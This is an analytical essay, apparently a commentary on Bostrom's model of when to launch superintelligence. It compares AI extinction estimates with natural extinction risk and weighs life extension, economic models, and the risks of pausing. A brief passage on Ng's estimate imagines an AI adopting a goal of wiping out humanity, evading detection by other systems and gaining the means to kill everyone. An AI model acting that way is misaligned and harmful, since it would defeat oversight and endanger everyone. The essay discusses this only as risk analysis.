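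They think such confidence is unjustified. Some communities in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, but modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. This gap of over 100,000 years suggests that there was no fixed timetable for such behaviour. The evidence is fairly good for art but weaker for science, which may have had to wait for farming and a stable climate. The warm period that made farming possible began only about 10,000 years ago, and *Homo sapiens* had lived through just one earlier period like it.

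The extinction records of other species are therefore a valuable second source of evidence, because survivorship bias affects them much less than it affects our own. Humans could have evolved whether or not some extinct antelope lasted another million years.

### Whether modern societies are more fragile

In *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, Baum (2022), of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, argues that the long record of human survival gives little information about the civilisation that exists now. He accepts that asteroids and eruptions are about as frequent as they were in the Stone Age, but the society they would hit has changed. Hunter-gatherers, for example, did not depend on electricity.

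Solar storms are his clearest example. A large one disrupted telegraph systems in 1859, and estimates of how often such storms occur range from once a century to once in 500 years. Stronger storms struck in 660 BCE, 775 and 994. Solar storms did no harm for nearly all of human history, but one today could damage power networks, satellites and pipelines. The length of time people have survived doesn't reflect this newer danger.

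Natural events could also set off a war. With very bad luck, even a small asteroid that did only local damage could now start a nuclear war. Baum counts seven occasions between 1990 and 2018 when an object from space hit the atmosphere or the ground and prompted some kind of military reaction. Solar storms can cause false alarms too. In 1967 one interfered with an American early-warning radar station in Alaska, and US forces suspected that the Soviet Union was jamming it before an attack.

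Disease is the most worrying case. A lethal infection in the Stone Age might have killed one isolated band and left no trace, while the same infection could now travel round the world by plane. Baum cites an estimate of 1.6% a year for pandemics that kill at least 0.1% of humanity, a threshold that COVID-19 passed on the higher estimates of its death toll. But a pandemic that killed everyone, including people on remote islands, would have to be far more severe. Baum doesn't claim to know how likely such a pandemic is, only that the long record cannot rule out a high figure.

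The objection holds for collapse. Civilisation is only about 10,000 years old and global civilisation is much younger, so 200,000 years of human survival is little evidence that power grids and supply chains would survive a severe shock. Baum thinks a collapse might matter nearly as much as extinction if the survivors never recovered. A collapse without recovery would also count as an existential catastrophe.

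It weakens the claim about extinction much less. Baum accepts that any natural hazard nobody could survive must be very rare, or humanity would probably have met it already. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had also said that their ceiling covers only risks that have stayed the same or fallen. They offer a test for risks that have risen. A claim that natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year implies that modern conditions have multiplied the danger by at least 14, using their most cautious ceiling, or at least 870, using their lowest. Most of the risk would then come from air travel, crowded cities or factory farms, which people can change.

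The argument that everyone will die anyway relies on deaths that nature imposes whatever people do. Deaths in a nuclear war that began with a meteor mistaken for an attack would not qualify, because the war would also require thousands of missiles ready to launch, a danger that people have made and might remove. An estimate of the total risk in a world without advanced AI should still include such a war.

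### How estimates for AI compare

Ord, who helped calculate the 2019 upper limit, published his own estimates for the next century in 2020. He put existential risk from AI at about 1 in 10, a thousand times his estimate for all natural causes combined. Existential risk includes outcomes other than extinction.

Several prominent people have since given similar or higher figures. Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10% within a decade in September 2026, while publicly supporting a colleague who had resigned from Anthropic in protest. Fortune (2026) reports that he also said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists his figure with those of the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton (10% to 20%) and Elon Musk (up to 20%). It also includes Dario Amodei's 2025 estimate of 25%, which was for things going very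 badly and not only for extinction.

A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1 in 95 a year. That is about 900 times the upper limit of 1 in 87,000 for natural extinction, and 9,000 times the limit based on the whole genus. Even if Hubinger's estimate were a hundred times too high, the risk from AI would still be well above the risk from nature.

Unlike the natural figure, which rests on a long record, the AI figures rest on judgement. No past civilisations that built superintelligence are available to study, and humanity's 200,000 years without it are no evidence about what will happen with it. A short record is not a good substitute. Baum's rule of thumb puts the yearly chance of something that has never happened at 1/(3*n) after *n* years without it. For natural extinction this gives about two in a million. For a nuclear catastrophe it gave about 0.4% in 2022, 77 years after the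 first bomb. Applied to the four years since the release of ChatGPT, it would give about 8% for AI, but that figure is high only because the record is so short.

Judgements also vary enormously. The AI researcher and investor Andrew Ng, in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), multiplies three guesses to illustrate how one might estimate the risk over the next hundred years:

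- The chance that a leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity is 1 in 1,000.
- The chance that other leading systems fail to notice or stop it is 1 in 100.
- The chance that it gains the means to kill everyone is 1 in 100.

The product is 1 in 10 million, far below even the lowest ceiling on the risk of natural extinction. Ng calls the calculation hypothetical and his assumptions debatable, but he believes the risk is vanishingly small.

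Breaking a vague fear into steps helps show where people disagree, but these steps are not independent. An AI clever enough to obtain the means to kill everyone would probably also be good at avoiding detection, and other systems built in similar ways might share its faults. If the first step had a 1 in 1,000 chance and each of the others then had an even chance, the overall probability would be 1 in 4,000, or 2,500 times Ng's estimate. Ng also considers only one route to extinction. He based his figure for the first step partly on how well the systems of 2023, which were far from superintelligent, avoided accidental harm.

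Ng's and Hubinger's estimates differ by a factor of at least a million, even though Hubinger's covers a period only a tenth as long. The highest and lowest ceilings for natural extinction in the table differ by a factor of about 60. Ng suspects that many people who raise the alarm gain from it through publicity, donations or rules that keep out competitors. Some probably do, but people who invest in AI also gain from reassurance, so we can't judge from motives which guess is better.

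As with AI, people have to guess at the risk of extinction from nuclear war. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues recall that President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk that year would have been at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious upper bound on the yearly risk of natural extinction. This estimate multiplies Kennedy's judgement by an assumption, but few people would dismiss the danger of the crisis for that reason.

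### How much natural risk AI could remove

Some defenders of rapid AI development argue that holding AI back is itself dangerous. Ng told the Senate that AI is a critical part of the response to pandemics and climate change, and that any assessment should count the risks AI lowers as well as those it raises. In Marketplace's *“Superagency” explores how AI can enhance human potential to new heights* (2025), the investor Reid Hoffman says that only AI could detect a pandemic much worse than COVID-19 and develop vaccines quickly enough, and that precautions against killer robots therefore raise the existential risk from disease.

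Any risk that AI removes should count in its favour, but AI can't remove more natural extinction risk than there is. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the total over a century is about 1 in 870, or 0.11%. Abolishing every natural threat to the species tomorrow would therefore offset an extinction risk from AI of at most 0.11% over the same century. A 10% risk from AI would be about 87 times that. The upper limit for the whole genus gives a total of 1 in 8,700 over a century, and even the extremely cautious figure of 1 in 14,000 a year gives only 1 in 140.

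At a rate of 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance of natural extinction over 10,000 years is about 11%. A permanent protector would therefore be worth much more than one that lasted a century, though it could start a few decades late and still provide nearly all of that protection.

Even if the annual chance of natural extinction were at its upper bound of 1 in 87,000, it would cause an average of only about 92,000 deaths a year, roughly half a day's ordinary mortality. AI could save far more people now alive by treating common diseases or preventing disasters well short of extinction, such as another COVID-19, than by preventing natural extinction. Those benefits would lower individual mortality, not the natural extinction rate.

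Not all AI tools that help protect against natural hazards require superintelligence. Ng's own example is ClimaX, a Microsoft model that helps researchers understand weather and climate. People don't generally fear that a weather model will wipe out humanity, and much the same is true of software that searches for asteroids or designs a particular vaccine. Someone who wants protection from natural hazards can support such tools and still oppose building a system that might kill everyone.

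Hoffman and Ng have a stronger case when the danger is not purely natural. Climate change is largely human-made, and so is much of the pandemic risk that Baum describes, because modern travel and farming amplify it. Someone could also engineer a pathogen worse than any in nature. The limit of 1 in 870 doesn't apply to these threats, so AI might reduce extinction risk by much more than that. But estimating how much risk AI would prevent is then as much a matter of judgement as estimating how much it might cause. Any estimate of the reduction also has to account for the possibility that AI makes some of these threats worse, for instance by helping someone design a pathogen.

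## How much the case depends on life extension

Preventing natural extinction could offset only a small part of the risk from AI, so the argument for accepting a large risk depends mainly on what AI could do about ordinary death. Bostrom's limit of 97% assumes that a successful launch gives people another 1,400 years on average. When a reader said the number looked arbitrary, Bostrom agreed he had picked it "somewhat arbitrarily" to show that life expectancy can rise even at a high risk of catastrophe.

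### If AI adds fewer years

Suppose people have 40 years left without superintelligence and *L* years after a successful launch. A launch then raises life expectancy only if the catastrophe probability is below 1 − 40/*L*. The table gives this limit for several values of *L*, along with the best delay before launch under Bostrom's timing formula if safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year.

| Years left after a successful launch | Highest acceptable risk, now or never | Best wait from a 20% risk | Best wait from a 50% risk |
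|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 33% | 10.8 years | 19.5 years |
| 80 | 50% | 7.0 years | 15.7 years |
| 200 | 80% | 2.5 years | 11.2 years |
| 1,400 | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 1 billion | Almost 100% | 5 months | 9.1 years |

Even someone who expected AI to double everyone's remaining life, without improving its quality, should refuse an immediate launch if the existential risk were above 50%. If the risk started at 50% and could fall, they should wait nearly 16 years. The waits given by the formula are too short, because it overstates how many people die during a short delay.

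When people can wait for a safer system, raising the assumed lifespan from 1,400 years to a billion shortens the best wait by only about three months if the initial risk is 50%, because a longer life is also more worth protecting. Overestimating how long people would live could matter far more than underestimating it. The reader who called the number arbitrary also thought that a lifespan of a million or a billion years would make immediate launch the best choice in all but extreme cases, which is right if the only alternative is never to launch.

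A safe superintelligence might also fail to cure ageing. If it had a 10% chance of giving people the 1,400 years and otherwise left them with 40, they could expect 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40 = 176 years, and the limit would be about 77%. With a 1% chance, they could expect 53.6 years, and the limit would be about 25%. With a chance of one in a thousand, it would be about 3%. So the argument requires thinking that a cure is more than a remote possibility, but not being confident that AI will find one.

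Another commenter asked why everyone should be expected to get the treatment. If only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires lived for 1,400 years, average remaining life would rise from 40 years to about 40.0005, and the highest acceptable risk would be about 1 in 80,000. If one person in ten got the treatment, the average would be 176 years and the highest acceptable risk would be 77%, the same as for a 10% chance of a cure for everybody. But the other nine in ten would be risking their remaining 40 years without getting the treatment, so the average would be a poor guide to whether they should accept the risk.

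### If later years count for less

The simple formula counts a person's eight-hundredth extra year as much as the first. Most people probably value the first few decades more. Bostrom allows for this with a number γ that measures how quickly additional years lose value. In a simplified version, without discounting or any change in quality, a lifespan of *L* years is worth *L*^(1−γ). A launch is then worthwhile if

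*x* < 1 − (40/1,400)^(1−γ).

| γ | Value of 1,400 years compared with 40 | Highest acceptable risk for 1,400 years | Highest acceptable risk for doubling 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 times | 97% | 50% |
| 0.15 | 21 times | 95% | 45% |
| 0.26 | 14 times | 93% | 40% |
| 0.35 | 10 times | 90% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 6 times | 83% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 1.4 times | 30% | 7% |

Bostrom takes γ = 0.26 as typical of estimates in health economics and tests values from 0.15 to 0.35. The results change only moderately within that range. His fuller model uses a 3% discount rate and assumes life is twice as good after the launch. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 6.7 years when added years keep their full value, 8.4 years at γ = 0.26 and 9.0 years at γ = 0.35. The change is larger if safety work cuts the risk by only 1% a year. Immediate launch is then best when added years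 keep their full value, but the best wait is 4.4 years at γ = 0.26.

He concludes that even substantial aversion to risk doesn't radically change the result. That is true for the values he tests, but a curve that describes how people value ordinary lifespans may not hold for lives of many centuries, which nobody has experienced. He also tries a curve that levels off completely. With his settings and no discounting, no lifespan could be worth more than about 250 years at full value, and the limit on acceptable risk for a 1,400-year lifespan would be about 85%.

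People can roughly estimate their own γ by asking themselves what risk of immediate death they would accept to double their remaining years. Someone who would accept at most 10% has a γ of about 0.85, and would accept at most about 42% for 1,400 years. I suspect many people are at least that cautious, though their answers may also reflect worries about their families or living in poor health.

### Jones on riches and longer lives

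In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk a society should accept for faster economic growth. He finds that longer lives change the answer much more than greater wealth does.

In his first model, he assumes for illustration that AI makes consumption grow by 10% for each year it runs, and that each of those years carries a 1% chance of extinction. Society should keep the AI running until a year of life is worth ten times average annual consumption, because at that point the expected loss from a 1% chance of extinction equals the gain from 10% growth. In the United States, a year of life is now worth about six times annual consumption ($250,000 against $40,000).

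As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Jones also uses γ, but to measure how quickly extra consumption loses value. If the yearly risk of extinction is 1% and γ = 1, society should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times as rich and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. At γ = 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk has reached 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, society should not run the AI at all for either value of γ.

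In his second model, humanity faces a single extinction risk at the start. If it survives, consumption grows by 10% a year instead of 2%, or becomes infinite at once. AI may also cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%. The highest acceptable risks are as follows.

| γ for consumption | 10% growth, same death rate | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption, same death rate | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
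|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

At γ = 2 or more, even infinite wealth justifies little risk, because consumption can only make a year of life so good. Living longer avoids that ceiling. Jones says that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units", since both change how long people can expect to live. But this treats each added year as worth as much as the last, apart from discounting. If later years lose value, his limits on the risk worth accepting for longer lives are also too high.

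Discounting also lowers Jones's figures. With γ = 2 and 10% growth, putting Bostrom's 1,400 years into Jones's formula raises the limit from 29% to only about 50%. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year after allowing for births, so most of the added centuries count for very little.

Jones's model overstates the benefit of halving the death rate. It assumes the same death rate at every age, so halving it doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Actually, from early middle age onwards, a person's chance of dying each year doubles roughly every eight years. Halving it at every age would give a 70-year-old the death rate of a 62-year-old and add about eight years of life. Under Bostrom's simple formula, raising remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 48 would justify a risk of at most 17%. Life expectancy could approach 1,400 years only if medicine stopped the death rate from rising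 with age.

One of Jones's results seems to contradict the usual argument from future generations. If society hardly discounts the future, wealth alone justifies even less risk, as expected. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%. This is because births continue at the same rate while deaths fall, so the population grows faster forever. In Jones's simpler example, the number of births each year is fixed, so doubling lifespans doubles the population and justifies a risk of up to 50%.

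Both results assume that longer lives mean more people alive at once. If resources limited the population to ten billion, people who lived twice as long could have only half as many children, and the total number of years lived would stay the same. On an impersonal view, longer lives would then be no gain in themselves, although better health or the avoidance of grief might still count. Life extension is therefore a much stronger reason to accept risk on a person-affecting view, which doesn't count the children who would no longer be born.

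Jones also remarks that the AI systems most likely to transform living standards are the ones most likely to threaten humanity. The same may be true of systems that could cure ageing. A modest system might be safe because it is too weak either to cure ageing or to threaten humanity. If so, a safe launch would be some evidence that the system could not deliver 1,400 years of life, and the limit should be correspondingly lower.

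### Longer lives without superintelligence

Bostrom's comparison also changes if people can live longer without superintelligence. Suppose ordinary medicine raised average remaining life from 40 years to 80, while a successful launch still offered 1,400. The highest acceptable risk in the now-or-never choice would fall only from 97% to 94%, but people would lose much less by waiting. If the risk started at 50% and fell by 10% a year, the best wait would rise from 9.4 years to about 15, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to 10%. If medicine raised average remaining life to 200 years, the best wait would be about 24 years and the risk at launch about 4%.

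Bostrom accepts that a medical breakthrough could push the best launch date back a lot, even before anyone had received the treatment. In his example, people who became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years might prefer to wait 50 years for a very safe system. About as many people would die during that wait as in nine and a half years at today's death rate, because the rate would be a tenth of today's for the last 45 years.

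In his model with a pause after AGI exists, he also tries cutting the death rate immediately to one in 1,400. At a 3% discount rate, the best pauses become longer, but not dramatically, because the fastest safety progress comes early and discounting then outweighs the small remaining gains. Halving the discount rate makes the pauses much longer when the starting risk is high. He thinks launching eventually could be best even if nobody died of anything, because life afterwards might be far better.

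A forum commenter complained that Bostrom models the pace of safety research in great detail but never estimates how likely a medical breakthrough in life extension is. The commenter considered such a breakthrough the most reasonable alternative way to save the people now alive, and wanted it in the main analysis instead of in a check on the results. Bostrom gave no numerical estimates in his reply, but said that progress in longevity medicine has been slow and that expensive treatments might take a long time to reach most of the world. He added that AI might speed up the research before it became superintelligent, which he takes as another reason to hold any pause as late as possible.

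The missing probability matters, but a small one would not overturn the now-or-never result. If ordinary medicine had a 10% chance of giving people 1,400 years in time, they could expect 176 years without a launch, and the limit on acceptable risk would be 87%. A 50% chance would lower it to 49%. The critic's point about timing is stronger, because the argument for hurrying depends on people dying while they wait. A treatment that added even a few decades would keep many of them alive for a later, safer launch.

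Other commenters suggested cryonics, which means preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. If cryonics works, someone who dies before a launch might still benefit from the launch, so waiting does less harm. Bostrom thinks there is a reasonable chance that existing methods preserve people well enough, and may have done so for decades. But hardly anyone signs up, and he regards the social obstacles as formidable, so for the great majority of people cryonics does not reduce the harm of delay.

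### What is known about slowing ageing

Life expectancy has risen enormously since 1900, mainly because fewer people die young. Jay Olshansky and colleagues studied how it changed between 1990 and 2019 in the countries where people live longest. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now* (2024), they found that average life expectancy was still rising, but more slowly, and that the maximum lifespan had not changed. They consider radical life extension implausible this century unless somebody finds a way to slow ageing. According to TIME, Olshansky says that clean water, vaccines and better surgery have already delivered most of the gains they can.

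This is good evidence that curing one disease after another will not produce lifespans of centuries, but much weaker evidence about treatments aimed at ageing. William Mair, who studies the biology of ageing at Harvard, points out that no country put such treatments into practice during those three decades. The data therefore cannot show how long people would live if medicine changed the ageing process.

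Earlier predictions of a limit to life expectancy have also failed. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, a January 2026 paper, notes that many people in the 1960s thought death rates had little further to fall, just before better treatment of heart disease reduced them substantially. Life expectancy is still rising in parts of Spain, northern Italy and Switzerland, though progress has slowed across much of western Europe. A similar medical advance, perhaps against cancer or dementia, might add several years, which would put the maximum acceptable risk far closer to 17% than to 97%.

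The evidence from animals is more encouraging. Worms, flies and mice live longer when researchers feed them 20% to 30% less, and they also develop cancer and heart disease later. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* (2025) reports that silencing a single gene nearly doubled a worm's lifespan. Researchers are also trying to clear out damaged cells that cause inflammation and to reprogram old cells into a more youthful state. But Mair says there are no definitive data on whether eating less slows ageing in people, and that he doesn't yet know whether humans might one day live to 300.

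*Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension* (2025), co-written by an expert in cancer cell biology, doubts that reprogramming or any other prominent proposal will let people live as long as they like. The body's parts depend on each other in such complicated ways that stopping ageing without serious side effects would be very hard. The oldest person on record, Jeanne Calment, died at 122, so even a lifespan of 150 years would far exceed any on record.

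Optimists reply that nobody needs a 1,400-year treatment straight away. If a first treatment gives people 20 more years, researchers have 20 years to find the next one, and people might stay ahead of ageing indefinitely. This idea is called "escape velocity", and de Grey's *Escape Velocity* (2004) used it in an early case for taking extreme life extension seriously. Some experts had reassured the public that medicine could extend life by only about 30%. De Grey instead agreed with the bioethicist Leon Kass, who opposed life extension but argued that modest success in science often leads to much more, though more than twenty years later medicine has yet to produce that modest success.

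In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei argued that powerful AI might bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten, and could plausibly extend the human lifespan to about 150 years. That would leave a typical 30-year-old with 120 more years, for which the simple limit is 67%. Amodei runs a company that sells AI, so he has an interest in being believed, but his estimate is far lower than the 1,400 years in Bostrom's model.

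AI has already contributed to research on ageing. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that a specialised model it developed with Retro Biosciences had redesigned proteins that reprogram cells, and that the new versions raised markers of reprogramming more than fifty-fold in the laboratory. In a small trial published the same year, rentosertib, a drug designed with AI, appeared to improve lung function in patients with a fibrosis that mostly affects older people. Neither result shows that AI has slowed ageing in anyone. Both came from systems far short of superintelligence, so they support the hope that medicine can progress without superintelligence as much as the hope that superintelligence might add to that progress.

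Bostrom expects near-AGI systems to have little immediate effect on death rates, because new medicines need long clinical trials and then worldwide distribution. Superintelligence might shorten this process, but directly testing whether a treatment extends life would still mean following patients for years. Researchers can now use biological measurements to estimate how quickly a person is ageing, which could give earlier answers if those measurements turn out to predict survival. Nobody can derive a probability of success from the existing evidence. Chances of 10% and 1% both seem defensible, but they imply acceptable risks of 77% and 25%, respectively.

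### Whether people want centuries more

The value of a longer life also depends on whether people want one. *Tragedy and delight* (2011) observes that many find even a lifespan of 150 years unnerving, although they welcome the last century's gains in life expectancy. In a 2013 Pew Research Center survey, 38% of American adults said they would want treatments that slowed ageing and let the average person live to at least 120, and 56% said they would not. In the more recent online poll described earlier, 66% said they would choose to live for ever.

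The two questions differed in ways that probably explain much of the gap. In the later poll, people would have perfect health and youth and could change their minds, whereas someone answering Pew could easily have imagined decades in a nursing home. Someone who isn't sure she wants a very long life can also want the option of one, so that she can decide later.

*The irrationality of human confidence that an ageless existence would be better* (2024) argues that people cannot know whether life without ageing would be better or worse than life now, so it is irrational to devote themselves to achieving it. The uncertainty is real, but its effect on the calculation is limited. If there were an even chance that all the added years would be worthless, 1,400 years would count as 720, and the limit would still be 94%. The limit would fall much further only if one were fairly confident that the extra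 years would be worthless, or thought that they might be bad and that people would be unable to end them.

People who hold the "full cup" view, that years beyond about seventy add little, come close to that confidence. Bostrom distinguishes this view from "fair innings", the idea that people who die earlier than normal have missed their fair share of life. If most people lived to 500, a fair innings would be longer, but the cup would still be full at about seventy.

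On a strict version, a 30-year-old who was going to reach seventy anyway would gain nothing from living longer, so only a better quality of life could justify the risk. If life became twice as good, the limit would be 50%. But a milder version makes little difference. If each year after seventy counted one-tenth as much as an earlier year, the 1,400 years would be worth 40 + 136 = 176, and the limit would be 77%. It would fall to 25% only if later years counted one-hundredth as much.

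The doctor and bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel defended a similar age limit in his 2014 essay *Why I Hope to Die at 75*, arguing that people's minds and bodies decline so much after that age that their remaining years become a burden. His objection is to decline, so it would be much weaker if people of 90 had the health of people of 25, which is also Bostrom's answer to the full cup. It would remain strong if AI only prolonged old age, which is roughly what medicine has done so far. Mair says that helping more people reach old age has also left them with far more chronic disease.

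Even today, old people seem to value extra time more than others expect. In the study of hospital patients aged 80 and over that Bostrom cites, the people who might have to make decisions for the patients systematically underestimated how reluctant the patients were to trade time for better health. Patients who were still alive a year later were willing to give up even less time. The survivors may have been in better condition than those who died, but the results make it risky to rely on what younger people say about when they will have lived long enough.

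## What waiting costs and what cannot be undone

People who want longer lives can wait for a safer AI system instead of accepting the risk of launching one today. The harm from waiting depends on the baseline. At a natural extinction rate of 1 in 87,000 a year, the upper bound inferred from how long humanity has survived, a 50-year delay carries about a 0.06% risk of extinction. At the individual mortality rate of 2.5% a year in Bostrom's model, about 71% of the people now alive would die in that time. For a population of eight billion, that is an expected 4.6 million deaths from natural extinction and 5.7 billion from age, disease and accident.

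The 71% is somewhat too high because Bostrom assumes a constant death rate, but probably more than half of the people alive today would die within 50 years. So one person can say that we lose almost nothing by delaying, another can say that we lose billions of lives, and both can have correct figures.

### How long to wait for humanity's sake

Bostrom's timing formula finds the launch date that gives existing people the most remaining life. Bostrom also mentions an older and simpler model, Damon Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), which weighs AI risk against the background risk to the whole species. In Binder's model, a launch either kills everyone or makes humanity safe for good, and until the launch some other catastrophe could end the species in any year. Let *μ* be the yearly chance of such a catastrophe, *p*₀ the AI risk today and *r* the rate at which safety work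 reduces it. The chance that humanity lasts until year *t* and then survives the launch is

e^(−*μt*)(1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)).

Suppose the AI risk has fallen to *p*. Another year of safety work lowers it by about *rp*. During that year something else wipes out humanity with probability *μ*, which costs humanity its future only if the launch would have gone well, so the expected loss is *μ*(1 − *p*). The gain and the loss are equal when

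*p* = *μ*/(*μ* + *r*).

When the AI risk is small, this amounts to waiting as long as each extra year reduces AI risk by more than the yearly background risk.

If the AI risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, it is 0.3% after 40 years, and waiting one more year would cut it by another 0.03 percentage points. That reduction is about 26 times the natural extinction risk for the year, so waiting is still worthwhile, and it remains so until about year 71. Binder's own example uses a higher background risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, which could include nuclear war and engineered diseases. At that rate, the best wait is about 29 years.

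| Whose survival counts, and the yearly risk while waiting | Best wait | AI risk at launch | People now alive who die first | Average remaining life of people now alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing people, 2.5% | 8 months | 19% | 2% | 1,121 years |
| Humanity, 1 in 1,000 | 29 years | 0.9% | 52% | About 690 years |
| Humanity, 1 in 87,000 | 71 years | 0.01% | 83% | About 270 years |

The starting risk and the rate of safety progress are the same in every row, so the difference between eight months and 71 years comes from the choice of whom to protect and from what. The difference grows if safety work is slower. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, the best wait for humanity is about 79 years at the higher background rate and more than 500 years at the natural one, while launching at once is best for existing people.

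Someone who cares about both people now alive and future generations can get most of what humanity gains from waiting fairly early. If work cuts the AI risk by 10% a year, the risk falls to a tenth every 22 years. A 22-year wait would lower it from 20% to 2%, and people now alive could still expect about 810 more years on average. A commenter on Bostrom's paper calculated that if people gave up half of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations, the launch would come at least 28 years from now in every scenario in the paper's main timing table. In the example used here, it would come after about 38 years, with an AI risk of 0.35%.

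Binder's model also has a strange consequence if the background risk never falls below some fixed level. Humanity is then certain to die out eventually without superintelligence, so never launching is worse than launching, however dangerous the launch is. With no safety progress at all, it would be right under the model to launch immediately even at a 99% risk of extinction.

That follows because the model gives no value to anything short of permanent safety. At an extinction risk of 1 in 87,000 a year, humanity could expect another 87,000 years without superintelligence, and most people would not give those up for a 1% chance of something better. The model also assumes that superintelligence would end every other threat and that nothing else could. If people lowered the background risk themselves, for instance by eliminating nuclear weapons, they could wait longer for a safe system and might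 never need one to survive.

Binder points out that a government may face much greater danger than humanity does. A government that put its own chance of destruction at 1% a year would want to launch once the AI risk fell to about 9%, long before it reached the 0.9% that would be best for humanity at a background risk of 1 in 1,000. He therefore warns that sharing a safety technique could raise the risk of extinction, because it might make such a government want to launch too soon. But sharing only has this effect if the government would otherwise have waited. If it was going to launch at 9% anyway, a technique that cuts the risk to 5% still helps.

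### Keeping the choice open

People who delay a launch can still go ahead later if they decide they were too cautious, but nobody would be left to correct the mistake if a launch caused human extinction. This gives people a reason to wait even if safety work makes no progress, as long as they might learn how large the risk is.

Suppose the risk of extinction from launching an AI is equally likely to be 0.1% or 40%, and five years of research would reveal which. Launching now would carry about a 20% risk. Someone who mainly wants humanity to last another thousand years could wait and launch only if the risk turns out to be 0.1%. The chance of natural extinction over a thousand years is at most about 1.1%, so if a safe launch removed that threat, the total risk under this plan would be at most about 0.6%.

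The same research would be useless to people who count only their own expected years. If safety work couldn't lower the risk, they would accept even a 40% risk, since the limit in Bostrom's simplest model is 97%. At his death rate, 12% of them would die during the five-year wait for an answer that wouldn't change their decision. So the value of keeping the choice open depends on whether finding a high risk would stop the launch.

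Bostrom grants that superintelligence could arrive through many small advances and deployments rather than a single launch. While systems are still weak enough to withdraw if they misbehave, people can learn a lot from using them, so waiting isn't the only way to get information.

Deaths during a delay are irreversible too. A superintelligence launched in 2076 could not help someone who died of cancer in 2040. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

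If people wait too long, later generations still get the cures that earlier ones missed, whereas after extinction nobody does. That difference matters a great deal to anyone who cares about later generations, but not to someone who counts only people now alive, because a hundred-year delay would rule out a very long life for nearly all of them as surely as a failed launch would. The delay would still leave them their ordinary lives, which a failed launch would cut short.

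Many people in the AI industry want the ability to slow down. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement from 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, warns that society may need "the option to buy time" but lacks the tools to do so. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The employees did not ask for an immediate pause, and someone who thinks AI should go ahead at full speed today could still sign, since the option has little downside until somebody uses it.

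### Taking the same risk every year

Ordinary causes kill about 0.8% of the world's population each year. If extinction is bad only because it kills everyone now alive, this suggests that slowing AI down by a year is justified only if it would cut the risk of extinction by more than about one percentage point.

In an online debate about the rule, one participant objected that people who followed it consistently would accept a 1% risk of extinction every year in exchange for speed. Humanity's chance of surviving a century of this would be 0.99^100, or about 37%, so a rule meant to save lives would have about a 63% chance of causing extinction.

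Another participant replied that people need not keep making the bet, because they would have little reason to take the risk again once a safe superintelligence had cured ageing. On this view, only the risk of getting there matters. This is a good answer if one launch decides the outcome, but it fails if companies release one system after another, each with its own risk and none delivering the cure.

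The person who gave this reply still did not think the rule justified racing. Even counting only people now alive, they thought it probably made sense to wait about ten years before building vastly superhuman AI, because people could use weaker, controlled systems to reduce deaths in the meantime. This conclusion depends on a fairly high estimate of the danger and on the weaker systems being useful and safe.

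### How a pause could go wrong

Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Several would make AI more dangerous. If researchers kept improving chips and algorithms while a ban held back AI systems, AI could advance suddenly when the ban ended, without giving people a chance to adapt to weaker systems first. Work might move to secret programmes or to the countries least willing to cooperate. An exemption for national security could shift work from civilian companies to the military, where it would get less outside scrutiny.

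Other items on the list would damage later attempts at caution. If a pause came years too early, people might conclude it was pointless and refuse another when they needed one. If campaigners warned of disaster, governments ignored them and nothing happened, people would take the next warning less seriously. Shengjia Zhao, who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, also says that slowing down works only if it is international, and that doing it badly can make things worse.

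One commenter on Bostrom's paper replied that most of these describe a failed pause. The commenter thought a successful pause would also stop progress in chips and algorithms, and that large data centres are no harder to control than nuclear material. But campaigners for a pause can't choose which version politicians produce, so they need some idea of how likely it is to backfire.

Suppose that ten years of safety work would cut the AI risk from 20% to 7%, but that a pause might backfire and raise it to 40% instead. The pause would lower the overall risk as long as its chance of backfiring was below about 39%. Bostrom lists ways a pause could do harm but doesn't estimate their chances, so we can't tell from his list whether a pause would probably do harm.

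Bostrom also worries that a short pause could turn into a permanent ban without anyone deciding on one. People often plan to do something frightening and then put it off when the time comes. Even if everyone were perfectly consistent, a pause could become permanent because the people in charge might always be fairly young and healthy, with decades to spare. By the time those decades had passed, a new group with the same reasons for waiting would have replaced them. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, but is less sure about a world where one company or international body controlled the timing.

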